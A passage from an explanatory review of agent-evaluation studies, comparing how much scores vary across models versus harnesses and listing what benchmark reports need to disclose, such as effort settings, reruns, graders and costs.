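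Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data, adjusting for price and benchmark, and found that harnesses explained more of the variation than models did. This is weaker evidence than a full grid would provide, because most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark. They also compared many of the harnesses with a single general-purpose one, and a different baseline could have changed the size of the effects.

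### Why the studies seem to disagree

The spreads are easier to compare side by side. MASEval's figures are averages over its domains, and the others are medians. For the last two rows, the medians come from the studies' published scores:

| Study | Models | Harnesses or frameworks | Gap across models | Gap across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASEval | 3, similar in price | 3 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
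| ShellBench, all | 18 | 5 | 47.9 | 8.3 |
| ShellBench, five best | 5 | 5 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| *Harness-Bench*, general tasks | 10 | 7 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| *Finding the Right Fit*, command-line tasks | 5 | 4 | 50.0 | 11.1 |

The gap across harnesses is between 7 and 12 points in every row, even though the tasks and scoring differ. The gap across models ranges from 8 to 50 points depending on which models the researchers included, so the choice of models explains most of the disagreement. A developer deciding between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna should consider the model first, while one deciding between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 has about as much to gain from testing harnesses as from comparing the two models.

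Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model among frontier models of comparable ability. The evidence is compatible with this, but limiting the claim to comparable models makes it much more likely to hold, since such models differ little by definition.

Harnesses also matter less when they have little to do. Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, tested 22 frameworks on self-contained reasoning questions, and 12 of them averaged between 74.6% and 75.9% accuracy. Most of the others did worse because of faults in the software around the model. CAMEL had not finished one benchmark after 11 days because its context kept growing, and running Upsonic cost $1,434 in a day, partly because of retries.

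The gap is typically 7 to 12 points, but a few pairs of model and framework, such as Qwen in Goose, fail completely. Developers most need to find these failures, and a short trial of the pair they intend to use will often reveal them.

### What a comparison has to disclose

"LangGraph scored 32%" is not a usable result by itself. A reader needs to know what else was in the assistant and how much the score would vary if someone ran the test again. At a minimum, a report should disclose the following:

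| What to disclose | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model, provider and effort setting | Effort alone moved GPT-6.2 Astra by 15.9 points, and Kapoor and colleagues found providers changing a model without notice |
| Version of the framework or harness, and every change to its defaults | Li and colleagues had to raise a default limit on output in OpenHands, which could otherwise have cut answers short |
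| Prompts, tools and limits on steps, time and tokens | One assistant may have had better instructions or more chances to succeed |
| Number of attempts, and the treatment of crashes and reruns | A harness that often crashes looks better if the tester repeats the failed runs |
| The score of every pair, with its margin of error | An average hides interactions, and the best of several noisy scores is usually too high |
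| The grader, and its agreement with people for each harness | A grader may favour one harness's style of answer |
| Cost and time per attempt | Two harnesses with similar scores can differ threefold in price |
| Who built and tuned each assistant | A team may know its own harness better than the others |

All of this is still necessary when a study tests each model in each framework. Shen and Shen did so and kept the agents' roles fixed, but the managers' instructions differed between frameworks.

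Testers should also publish the result of each task and, where privacy allows, the full logs. Per-task results would allow the more precise comparison that wasn't possible with Auto-SLURP's totals. Logs can expose faults that scores don't show. Kapoor and colleagues found that one ready-made agent for τ-bench had real test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.
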